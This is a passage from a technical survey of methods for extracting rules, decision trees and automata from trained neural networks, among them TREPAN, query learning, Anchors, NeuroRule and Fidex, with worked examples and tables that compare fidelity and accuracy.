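where each word stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 otherwise. The network's answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a yellow tomato, neither weighted sum can exceed 0, whatever the size, so both units are off and the total is −1. A small red tomato also gives a total of −1. For a medium or big red tomato, both units have the value 1 and the total is 1. The rules are therefore "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe", and every other tomato is unripe.

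If six units have 100 rules each, there are 10¹² ways to combine them by picking one rule from each unit. Lal and Mithal keep the number of combined rules small by fixing the order of the inputs. A rule can mention an input only if it also mentions every input before it. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so combining the six lists gives at most about 600 rules.

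A drawback of the fixed order is that it splits broad rules into narrower ones. If colour comes before size, the method cannot write "if big, then ripe" and has to write one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones. With an input that has 14 categories, one rule can become 14.

The rules match a ReLU network on every input, so their fidelity is 100% by construction. The method also accepts sigmoid units, but it treats them as switches, so the match is only approximate. Lal and Mithal tested it on networks with two hidden layers, the first with six units and the second with three. They counted only the rules for the positive class, since the other class can serve as the default.

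| Task | Possible inputs | Rules | Rules that apply to any training record | Fidelity of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |
| nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |

A network with only nine hidden units yielded 12,802 rules for the income task. The training data contain only 1,793 different records with a positive label, so a complete description of the network takes about seven times as many rules as there are different positive records.

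Keeping only the rules that apply to some training record makes the lists shorter, but it can remove the rules that explain the network's mistakes. On test cases that the network got wrong, the shorter list agreed with the network 98% of the time on the income data, but only 53% on the nursery admissions data and 54% on the car data. The last two figures are probably based on few cases, since the reported fractions are consistent with 32 errors for nursery admissions and 13 for cars.

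A computer can run a network this small on all 108,864 possible inputs almost instantly. A decision tree grown on the network's outputs until every leaf contains only one class would then have 100% fidelity, as rules read from the weights can.

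## When can queries to the network replace a search through rules?

When a network has too many possible inputs to try them all, a method can query it on some of them and learn rules from its outputs, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1994. An ordinary learning program is limited to a fixed set of labelled examples. If a trained network supplies the labels, the program can get as many examples as it needs, with one run of the network for each, and can choose the inputs that would be most informative.

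Their method learned both conjunctive and M-of-N rules, and they found it more efficient than conventional search, but it still tested candidates. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that the method used subset queries, which check whether all the inputs in a region belong to a given class. A subset query is a test of a candidate rule, so it is easy to answer for a single unit and much harder for a network with hidden layers. The method's successor, TREPAN, needs only the network's outputs for individual inputs.

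### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, explain how TREPAN builds its decision tree. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every input the same class. TREPAN then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs, and use its answers as labels in place of the true ones.
2. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity here refers only to those inputs.
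3. Generate more inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples, and query the network on them.
4. Split the leaf in two with the condition that best separates the network's classes.
5. Close any new leaf that appears to contain only one class.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every leaf is closed or the tree has 15 splits.

The numbers 1,000 and 15 are the settings from the 1995 experiments. The score in step 2 is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf with a reach of 0.20 and a fidelity of 0.70 scores 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060, and one with a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.50 scores 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. TREPAN expands the first leaf before the second, although the tree agrees with the network more often at the first.

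Step 3 deals with a weakness of ordinary tree-growing programs, which run out of data as the tree gets deeper. With 300 training records, four levels of even splits leave about 19 records in each leaf, too few to choose the next split reliably.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, using only values that the path allows. An M-of-N condition can be satisfied in several ways, so TREPAN picks from the listed conditions at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and enforces the ones it picks until M of them hold.

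Craven gives an example in which the path requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of "x₁ < 0.6" and "x₂ is true". If x₁ is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and x₂ is true half the time, these two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 given x₁ > 0.4. TREPAN therefore enforces the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. Both conditions then hold in 40% of the generated inputs. The correct share is 25%, so even in this example the inputs do not follow the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, contrary to what Craven writes. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that break a constraint would give the right proportions, but it could waste many draws.

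TREPAN never uses the same feature in two M-of-N splits on one path. Otherwise, finding an input that satisfies all the conditions on the path could become a hard satisfiability problem.

### The search for a split

TREPAN still searches for rules at one point, when it chooses an M-of-N split. It first finds the best single-condition split. It then repeatedly adds a condition, either leaving the threshold M unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps the change that improves the split most.

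The 1996 version measures improvement by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer. For the unit that turns on for "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", the uncertainty over all 16 inputs is 0.896 bits. The best single condition, B, gains 0.124 bits. The search then continues like this:

| Condition added | Threshold unchanged | Gain | Threshold raised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
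| C | 1 of {B, C} | 0.161 | 2 of {B, C} | 0.206 (kept) |
| D | 2 of {B, C, D} | 0.419 (kept) | 3 of {B, C, D} | 0.240 |
| not E | 2 of {B, C, D, not E} | 0.213 | 3 of {B, C, D, not E} | 0.896 (kept) |

After three additions, one split describes the unit completely. A tree that tests one input at a time would need nine splits.

With many possible conditions, some will improve the split slightly by chance. The 1996 version therefore adds a condition only if it changes the split significantly, as measured by a statistical test.

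TREPAN stops splitting a node when it can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach that node. By the formula in Craven's thesis, this takes 52 identical answers, fewer than the 59 that an exact calculation requires. TREPAN grows the tree one split at a time, so it also produces a series of trees of increasing size. It can test each on separate validation data and return the one with the highest fidelity.

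### How well the trees did

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease (13 features), recognising promoters (57 features), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins (64 features), and predicting the party of members of the US Congress (15 votes). They compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees directly from the data. C4.5 tests one feature at each split, and ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N splits. All figures are for test examples.

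| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN | Accuracy of C4.5 | Accuracy of ID2-of-3 | Fidelity of TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both other programs on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoters task. Learning from the network's outputs therefore worked better than learning from the original labels.

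The sizes of the trees are harder to compare, because an M-of-N split counts as one split but may list many conditions:

| Task | Splits: TREPAN | Splits: C4.5 | Splits: ID2-of-3 | Conditions: TREPAN | Conditions: C4.5 | Conditions: ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
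| voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

Craven and Shavlik argue that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. They have about as many conditions as C4.5's trees on two tasks, twice as many on promoters and less than a quarter as many on protein coding. TREPAN's trees for protein coding are smaller partly because the limit of 15 splits applied only to TREPAN.

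In his thesis, Craven tested the 1996 version of TREPAN on six classification tasks, and its fidelity ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 97.7% on voting. He explains that the promoter networks give substantial weight to many of the 57 positions, which a small tree cannot reproduce. For another of the tasks, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the trees described ensembles of 20 networks that voted on each case. These ensembles had an average of more than 10,000 weights and biases each. TREPAN can handle such an ensemble as easily as a single network because it queries the model without examining its internal structure.

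Craven also switched off parts of the program one at a time. Without M-of-N splits, the trees generally needed more splits to reach the same fidelity. Expanding the tree level by level, instead of starting with the highest-scoring leaf, made little difference on any of the six tasks. The main benefit of the scoring formula is that users can stop the tree at exactly the size they want.

### Inputs that never occur

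Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate combinations that don't exist. Suppose half the patients in a data set are men and 10% are pregnant. If TREPAN draws sex and pregnancy independently, 5% of the generated patients are pregnant men. The training data contains no such patients, so the network's outputs for them are of no interest, but the tree will still use splits to reproduce those outputs.

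TREPAN partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions at each new leaf from the training records that reach it. It uses the new estimates if they differ significantly from the old ones. Once the tree has split on sex, for example, TREPAN can stop generating records of pregnant men. In Craven's tests, however, this made almost no difference to fidelity.

Craven then tried leaving out the generated inputs, so that TREPAN learned only from the network's answers to its training inputs. Fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters and an English pronunciation task. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, which has 20,000 training examples. On the telephone task, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features of a telephone line are related, and Craven concludes that the generated inputs misled the program. Drawing inputs uniformly, without regard to the data, was even worse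 on this task.

When the features are closely related, more queries are useful only if the inputs are realistic. Craven suggests using real, unlabelled cases, such as DNA sequences whose function is still unknown. These cases are of little use for training the network, but the network can label them for TREPAN.

### Membership and equivalence queries

TREPAN comes with no guarantee that its tree will match the network, however many queries it makes. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied when a learner can be certain of finding exactly the right description. Two of her types of query are important here:

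- A membership query presents one input and returns its class. The queries that TREPAN makes are of this type.
- An equivalence query presents a complete description, such as a set of rules. The reply is "yes" if the description is right for every input. Otherwise, the reply is a counterexample, which in this case means any input on which the description and the network disagree.

Membership and equivalence queries together can replace a search when the network is monotone, meaning that changing an input from false to true never switches the output off. Angluin's method begins with no rules, which amounts to predicting "off" for every input, and makes an equivalence query. The counterexample is an input that switches the network on. Its true features form the first candidate rule, and the method tries to drop them one by one. To test a shorter rule, it sets the features in the rule to true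 and all others to false, then makes a membership query. If the network is still on, the shorter rule is correct.

If the network is monotone, one query is enough to test whether a feature can be removed from a rule. The query uses the input least likely to switch the network on among all those the shortened rule covers, so if this input switches it on, the others do too. The query serves the same purpose as the solver call in the search for an abductive explanation. When no more features can be removed, the method adds the rule to its description of the network and makes another equivalence query.

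If m conjunctive rules over n inputs can describe a monotone network, finding the rules takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. The four-input unit is monotone if "not E" replaces E as an input, so finding its four conjunctions takes at most five equivalence queries and 16 membership queries.

The method depends on counterexamples. Angluin describes a family of rule sets that would be impractical to learn if an equivalence query returned only "yes" or "no". With 40 inputs and 21 rules, any method would need more than a million queries in the worst case. With counterexamples, 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries are enough.

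### Learning Horn rules

A Horn rule joins conditions with "and" and draws one conclusion from them, without using "not" on either side. The conclusion of one Horn rule can be a condition of another, so a set of Horn rules can also describe how the inputs depend on each other.

Suppose a network receives three true-or-false inputs about a four-sided figure: whether it is a square, whether it is a rectangle and whether it is a rhombus. The network classifies each combination as possible or impossible. Only four of the eight combinations are possible: none of the three, rectangle only, rhombus only, or all three. The learner starts with no rules, so its description allows every combination. It makes an equivalence query after each change to the rules.

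| Counterexample | Combinations stored afterwards | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| square and rectangle, but not rhombus | {square, rectangle} | if square and rectangle, then rhombus |
| square only | {square} | if square, then rectangle; if square, then rhombus |
| rectangle and rhombus, but not square | {square}, {rectangle, rhombus} | the same two, and if rectangle and rhombus, then square |

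Each stored combination provides the "if" part of one or more rules, and the learner uses membership queries to find the conclusions. For the first combination, it queries the network about a figure that is a square and a rectangle but not a rhombus. The network outputs "impossible", so "rhombus" must follow. For {square}, it queries the network about a square that is not a rectangle and leaves "rhombus" unknown. The network again outputs "impossible", which means that such a figure is impossible whether or not it is a rhombus.

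The learner also compares every new counterexample with the stored combinations. The second counterexample shares only "square" with the first. The network also rejects a figure with only that property, so the learner replaces the stored combination with {square}, which gives broader rules. The third counterexample has nothing in common with {square}. A figure with none of the three properties is possible, so the empty overlap cannot produce a rule, and the learner stores the new combination separately. The next equivalence query returns "yes".

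This procedure finds any set of Horn rules exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the rule set and of the counterexamples.

### When sampling stands in for an equivalence query

A network can answer membership queries, but it can't directly answer equivalence queries. To answer one, a solver would have to prove every rule and show that the rules determine the answer for every input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows that the second task is also co-NP-hard for ReLU networks if the rules can combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or".

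Angluin suggests random testing as a practical substitute. The learner treats the first disagreement as a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the description, though sampling gives only a limited guarantee that the description is correct.

Persia and Ozaki (2022) tried this with an adapted version of the Horn-rule procedure in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*. They started from the records of 165 patients with liver cancer, which had many missing values. After splitting each measurement into low, middle and high ranges, they had 102 true-or-false variables. Horn rules have no "not", so they added a variable for the negation of each, which made 204.

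Their network did not predict survival from the other data. They turned the patients' records into Horn rules and trained the network to tell whether a possibly incomplete record, outcome included, was consistent with those rules. This gave them a known set of rules to compare with the extracted ones. The table shows how often the descriptions disagreed on random records:

| Comparison | Share of records with different answers |
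|---|---|
| original rules and network | 6.0% |
| extracted rules and network | 5.8% |
| extracted rules and original rules | 9.2% |
| decision tree and original rules | 8.4% |

The extracted rules had a fidelity of 94.2%. The learner stopped after about 60 hours, when it reached its limit of 100 equivalence queries. Its rule set included 20 of the original rules. Each of these had around 40 conditions, so it was closer to a description of a single patient than to a general statement about liver cancer.

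Persia and Ozaki emphasise that their method was twice as fast as the decision tree, which they also trained on the network's answers. However, the tree was slightly closer to the original rules. They don't report how often the tree disagreed with the network, but their other figures imply it was between 2.4% and 14.4% of the time.

With small samples in the experiment, the learner often found no counterexample and stopped with few rules or none. Its description could still be right on almost all random records, because so few of them break any rule. If every condition is equally likely to be true, false or unknown, about one record in 4 × 10¹⁹ breaks a given rule with 40 conditions.

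Persia and Ozaki used large samples. If the accepted error is 5%, their formula gives about 1.4 million records per equivalence query. Angluin's guarantee would require fewer than 1,500 records even for the hundredth query, so the extra records are useful only for finding rare counterexamples.

Using incomplete records creates another problem. The learner assumes that the network accepts an incomplete record exactly when it accepts at least one way of filling the gaps, but training does not guarantee this. For a single variable, which can be true, false or unknown, there are eight possible patterns of answers, and only four satisfy the assumption. No set of rules can explain the other four.

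### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, a list of numbers that carries information about what it has read. Researchers often describe such a network with a finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Angluin showed how to learn automata from membership and equivalence queries in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

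For example, suppose a network accepts sequences of 0s and 1s unless they contain two 1s in a row. It accepts the empty sequence, "0" and "1", so the first candidate is an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The counterexample is "11". It shows that the empty sequence and "1" must lead to different states, because adding a 1 produces an accepted sequence in the first case and a rejected one in the second. The rejected sequence "11" needs a third state. A few more membership queries determine how the states are connected, which completes the correct automaton.

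In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used the network's states to answer the equivalence queries. They divided the space of possible states into a limited number of regions and followed the automaton and the network in parallel.

Suppose that "0" and "1" bring the network into the same region but lead to different states of the automaton. The automaton accepts "01" and rejects "11", so the learner runs the network on both strings. If the network gives the same answers as the automaton, the region was too coarse and the learner splits it. If either answer differs, the learner has found a counterexample and corrects the automaton.

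Using conflicts to guide the search directs it to sequences where a mistake is likely, whereas random sampling may never produce a sequence that reveals the mistake. Running out of conflicts still doesn't prove that the extracted rules match the network, because a region contains infinitely many network states and the learner has checked only a few of them. The method also requires access to the hidden units, so it is no longer purely pedagogical.

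*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono et al., 2020) applies the idea to automata that give each sequence a number instead of a yes or no. It uses regression to relate the network's states to the automaton's.

### What remains hard

Golea (1996) showed in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases.

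Exact extraction is hard because a network can encode a 3SAT formula. If no true-or-false input satisfies the formula, the network's shortest exact description is the single rule "always off". A fast method that always found the shortest description would therefore solve 3SAT.

Membership queries alone can fail because the learner may need too many of them. If a network with 20 true-or-false inputs is on for just one combination, a learner may have to try 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 combinations before it knows which one.

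Equivalence queries might not be enough even if answering them took no computation. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) reviews what a learner could do with them. No known method uses them to learn ordinary lists of conjunctive rules, which may contain "not", in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method does exist if the learner can also get instant solutions to any problem in NP, but it produces a combination of several lists, and an input belongs to the class only if every list has a rule that applies to it. Cryptography provides strong evidence that, without instant solutions to NP problems, no fast method exists for learning Boolean circuits, which small networks of on/off units can imitate.

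The query methods get around these results by solving an easier problem or making stronger assumptions. TREPAN looks for a tree with at most 15 splits that agrees with the network on most of the inputs likely to occur, not for an exact description or the shortest one. The automaton learner assumes that a small number of states is enough, which is false for a network that has learned to match brackets nested to any depth.

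The Horn-rule learner assumes that the network follows Horn rules. If such a network accepts two combinations of properties, it must also accept the combination that has only the properties they share. A network that accepts "rectangle only" and "rhombus only" but rejects a figure with neither property breaks this condition, so no set of Horn rules can match it. A few membership queries can expose such a violation, but showing that no pair of inputs produces one requires a proof about the whole network.

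## What do beam search and evolutionary search add?

A network that classifies sentences or photographs rarely meets the assumptions needed for exact learning from queries. It also has too many inputs for an exhaustive search, and a solver usually can't prove a broad rule about it in a reasonable time. Heuristic search can still find rules for such a network because it tests only the candidates that look promising. However, an accepted rule may have counterexamples, and a better rule may exist among the candidates that the search never tested.

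### Precision and coverage around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, search for a rule that explains the network's decision on one input, x. Their method generates random variations of x. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", it replaces some words with others of the same part of speech, preferring words with similar meanings. Each candidate rule lists conditions that x satisfies, such as containing the word "not", and has two scores:

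- Its precision is the share of the variations satisfying the rule that get the same answer from the network as x does.
- Its coverage is the share of all variations that satisfy the rule.

An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 95%. In the example, the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor for the answer "positive". The method can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts a rule when the samples show with 95% confidence that its precision is at least τ. Among the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

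### The beam search

The method searches from general to specific and keeps several rules at a time, which together form the beam:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every variation.
2. Extend each rule in the beam by one more condition that x satisfies, in every possible way. Discard any extension that covers no more than the best anchor found so far, because further conditions can only reduce its coverage.
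3. Keep the ten extensions with the highest estimated precision.
4. Sample further variations for these ten where necessary to decide whether they are anchors, and remember the anchor with the highest coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no extensions are left.

Step 3 could use up many runs of the network if every candidate received the same number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. They solve it with KL-LUCB, an algorithm that concentrates the samples on the candidates that are hardest to separate. If a share p of a candidate's n samples got the same answer as x, KL-LUCB considers every precision q plausible for which

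n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β

The limit β rises with the required confidence and the number of candidates, and grows slowly as sampling continues. The example below keeps it at 5 for simplicity.

Take the four-input unit that turns on when at least three of "B", "C", "D" and "not E" hold, and an input that meets all four conditions. In the variations, B is true 10% of the time, C 20% and D 50%, while E is false 60% of the time, all independently. Suppose the beam has room for only one rule, and the first round has chosen "B". Three candidates are then possible, and each has had 100 samples:

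| Candidate | True precision | Samples with the same answer | Plausible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 80% | 80 | 65.6–90.5% |
| B and D | 68% | 68 | 52.4–81.3% |
| B and not E | 60% | 60 | 44.2–74.5% |

The algorithm compares the lower limit of the leading candidate, 65.6%, with the highest upper limit among the others, 81.3%. The gap of nearly 16 points exceeds the tolerance of 10, so the algorithm draws more samples for "B and C" and "B and D" but none for "B and not E". If the shares stay the same, the gap falls below 10 points after about 160 samples each, and the algorithm then chooses "B and C".

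"B and C" has a precision of 80%, so it is not an anchor. Adding either of the remaining conditions raises the precision to 100%, and the better choice, "B and C and not E", covers 1.2% of the variations. But "C and D and not E" is just as precise and covers 6%. The search missed it because requiring a rare condition raises precision more than requiring a common one. A beam of ten can keep all four single conditions and then all six pairs, so it finds the broader rule. A sentence of 30 words has 435 pairs, so even a beam of ten can miss good rules.

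*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of the method for text, points out that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, since shorter rules tend to cover more. In the example, the four anchors with three conditions cover between 1% and 6%, so length can't be used to choose between them.

Deciding whether a candidate is an anchor takes more samples the closer its precision is to 95%. With β still at 5, a candidate passes after 98 samples if all of them agree, but one with a precision of 97% needs about 1,000. An earlier version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), used Hoeffding bounds, which are equally wide at every precision. For a candidate with 95 agreeing samples out of 100, Hoeffding bounds give a lower limit of 79%, compared with 85% for the bounds above.

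### How far an anchor reaches

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They counted precision and coverage over separate test records this time, not over variations:

| Task | Average precision of an anchor | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| income above $50,000 | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| return to crime after prison | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| loans that turn out bad | 96.7% | 16.6% |

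Precision stayed close to the 95% target, but most anchors applied to few other cases. To describe a model more broadly, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a small set of anchors that together cover as many records as possible. For a collection of decision trees trained on the prison data, one anchor covered 4.8% of the test records on average, and ten chosen this way covered about half.

Anchors are narrowest near the boundary between two classes. For example, a model estimated a 57% chance that one person earned more than $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction needed nine of the person's twelve features.

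In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which explains a decision by a weighted sum of features. The students predicted a model's answers on new cases and could reply "I don't know". On the income task, after seeing one anchor, students answered 43% of the cases and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After a second explanation of each kind, their answers were right about equally often (87% for anchors and 90% for LIME).

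### The choice of variations

Whether a rule is an anchor can depend on how the method generates variations. Suppose D means that a loan applicant owns a car and E means that the applicant is paying off a loan on that car. Every real applicant with such a loan owns a car, so at least one of "D" and "not E" always holds for real applicants, and "B and C" is enough to keep the unit on. But if the method draws D and E independently, each true half the time, a quarter of the variations describe applicants with a car loan but no car. The precision of "B and C" then falls to 75%, and the search has to add a third condition.

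For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take the rest of each row from a single real record. The values taken from the record are therefore consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the ones the rule fixes. For images, the method keeps some patches of the original and covers the others with a different picture. One network still classified an image as a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog appeared to be underwater or to have a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such variations are unrealistic and that the resulting explanations can't be compared across images. *GANchors* (2019) replaces these collages with pictures from a generative model, which resemble the network's training data more closely.

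Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, argue that Anchors finds needlessly long rules because it samples features as if they were independent. Their alternative uses real records to estimate how likely the answer is to stay the same once certain features are fixed. It requires that probability to be at least 90% at every point of the box, whereas an anchor needs high precision only on average and so can contain a small region where it is always wrong.

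They compared the two methods on three data sets, using random forests instead of neural networks:

| Data | Conditions per rule, Anchors | Longest | Conditions per rule, alternative | Longest | Coverage of test records, Anchors | Coverage, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| criminal records | 1.83 | 11 | 1.60 | 7 | 23% | 30% |
| health survey | 1.80 | 16 | 1.30 | 7 | 31% | 41% |
| staff turnover | 0.82 | 21 | 1.15 | 9 | 74% | 76% |

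The averages are close, and Anchors has the lower average on staff turnover. The main difference is a small number of very long anchors. In the health survey, 704 of 991 anchors had a single condition, but 17 had ten or more.

Amoukou and Brunel also measured how stable the rules were. They added noise to an input 50 times, each time too little to change the prediction, and counted the different rules that resulted. Anchors gave an average of 7 to 14 different rules, depending on the data set, and the alternative gave 1.1 to 1.5. On the criminal records, Anchors produced seven different rules on average even without noise, because its samples differed from run to run. Some of this variation is harmless, since several anchors can be equally valid for one input, as in the four-input unit.

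*MAnchors* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations, so that it doesn't have to start every search from the empty rule.

### Evolving whole rule sets

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list several earlier extraction methods of this kind, including G-REX and NNGR. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) applies the approach to complete rule sets. Its system is pedagogical and shares only its name with a 1990s method, which the review classes as decompositional and which needs a special training procedure.

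Each member of the population is a list of rules of the form "if condition 1 and condition 2 and …, then class C". A condition compares a feature with a constant or with another feature, and can multiply a feature by a coefficient or raise it to a power. Each rule also has a coefficient that weights its vote. When several rules fire, the list predicts the class with the largest total weight. Each list ends with a default rule.

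This voting makes a single rule harder to interpret. A rule for "sick" with a weight of 0.5 loses to two rules for "healthy" with weights of 0.3 each, so a rule can be wrong on many of the cases it covers while the full set classifies them correctly.

New rule sets arise through crossover, which combines two parents in one of three ways:

- Cut both lists at random points and join the top of one to the bottom of the other. The new list can be longer or shorter than either parent.
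- Pick rules at random from both parents.
- Merge the conditions of rules that have the same conclusion.

Mutation then randomly changes a threshold, coefficient or comparison sign within a condition, adds or removes conditions within a rule, or adds, removes or reorders whole rules. It can also change the default. The system discards mutations that produce redundant conditions or contradictions, such as "age below 20 and age above 30".

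The main measure of fitness is agreement with the network, that is, fidelity over the available inputs.

In some runs, Kodavanti and colleagues add a second objective, to have as few conditions as possible in the whole set, as a stand-in for readability. They don't combine the two objectives into one score. The selection algorithm, NSGA-II, looks for rule sets that no other set beats. Take these five, for example:

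| Rule set | Agreement with the network | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 92% | 40 |
| Q | 90% | 12 |
| R | 89% | 11 |
| S | 80% | 2 |
| T | 88% | 15 |

Q agrees with the network more often than T and has fewer conditions, so Q dominates T. None of the four sets other than T dominates another, and they form the trade-off curve. NSGA-II ranks them ahead of T. If only three can survive, it removes one from the most crowded part of the curve, here Q or R, so the population keeps both short and precise sets.

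### Three experiments on medical data

Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network only on the 80%, 90% or 95% of records with values in the middle of the range, and kept the records with extreme values to test how well the network and the rules extrapolate. Each evolutionary run had a population of 100 and lasted 200 generations.

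In the first experiment, agreement with the network was the only objective. The second added the number of conditions. The third imitated a situation in which the original data are no longer available, so the system drew random inputs between each feature's lowest and highest value and recorded the network's answers. For comparison, Kodavanti and colleagues used EVOTER, an earlier system that evolves the same kind of rules directly from the true labels. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for the 90% split:

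| Test records | Network | EVOTER | NeuroRule, agreement only | NeuroRule, few conditions | NeuroRule, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer, middle | 97.9% | 91.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| breast cancer, extreme | 88.7% | 90.8% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| heart disease, middle | 88.0% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 83.3% |
| heart disease, extreme | 74.4% | 81.5% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
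| diabetes, middle | 72.6% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| diabetes, extreme | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.6% |

Learning from the network usually worked better than learning from the labels. Across all three splits, NeuroRule's rules from the first experiment beat EVOTER's in 15 of 18 comparisons. On extreme records, they also beat the network in seven of nine cases. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels and that short rules capture general principles.

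For rule extraction, however, being more accurate than the network is a mixed result. On heart disease with extreme values, the rules are right 10 percentage points more often than the network, so they must disagree with it on at least 10% of those records. For breast cancer with the 80% split, the difference is 15 points, so fidelity on the extreme records is at most 85%. The search optimises agreement with the network, but the tables contain only accuracy, so readers can't tell how well the rules describe the network.

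The second objective made the rule sets much shorter. For the 90% split, the average number of conditions fell from 73 to 1.9 for breast cancer, from 75 to 6.5 for heart disease and from 101 to 13.9 for diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues write that the shorter sets were generally more accurate, but they were more accurate in only eight of the 18 comparisons, less accurate in nine and equal in one. Accuracy therefore stayed about the same, which is a good result for sets with 86–97% fewer conditions. The paper also claims that NeuroRule's sets are consistently shorter than EVOTER's, but with the second objective, EVOTER's were shorter in three of nine cases.

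Without the original data, accuracy on middle records was 0.7 to 7.5 points lower than in the first experiment. Random inputs, like the artificial telephone records in Craven's tests of TREPAN, include many combinations that never occur, and reproducing the network's answers to them probably makes the rules less accurate on real patients.

### Adding one threshold at a time

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues use a simpler search in *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025). Fidex finds a rule for one input, and FidexGlo combines many such rules into a description of the whole network.

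Fidex needs a network whose answer can change only at known thresholds. Bologna and colleagues therefore add a layer after the inputs that rounds each value to one of a limited number of steps. With 50 steps, the thresholds for an input run from five standard deviations below its mean to five above, at intervals of a fifth of a standard deviation. A box rule that uses these thresholds can follow the network's boundaries exactly, but the network it describes includes the rounding layer.

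Fidex starts with the empty rule. At each step, it tries every threshold of every input variable and adds the condition that most increases the rule's fidelity. Fidelity here is the share of covered training records that the network puts in the same class as the chosen input. Suppose fidelity starts at 40%. The condition "x₁ > 3" leaves 50 records, 35 of them in the class (70%), and "x₂ ≤ 7" leaves 30, 24 of them in the class (80%), so Fidex adds "x₂ ≤ 7". If adding "x₁ > 3" then leaves 20 records that are all in the class, the rule is finished. In the experiments, the target was 100% fidelity within 20 steps, and a rule had to cover at least two training records.

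Two records are very little evidence for a rule. Even if the rule were chosen in advance, two randomly sampled records that agreed with it would rule out only exception rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. Fidex chooses its rules by searching through thousands of thresholds, which makes the evidence weaker still.

FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training record and sorts the resulting rules by the number of records they cover. It then accepts rules from the top of the list until they cover all the training records. On a small breast cancer data set, it extracted an average of 14 rules, with about two conditions each, from an ensemble of 25 networks. The rules' fidelity to the ensemble on test records was 99.4%.

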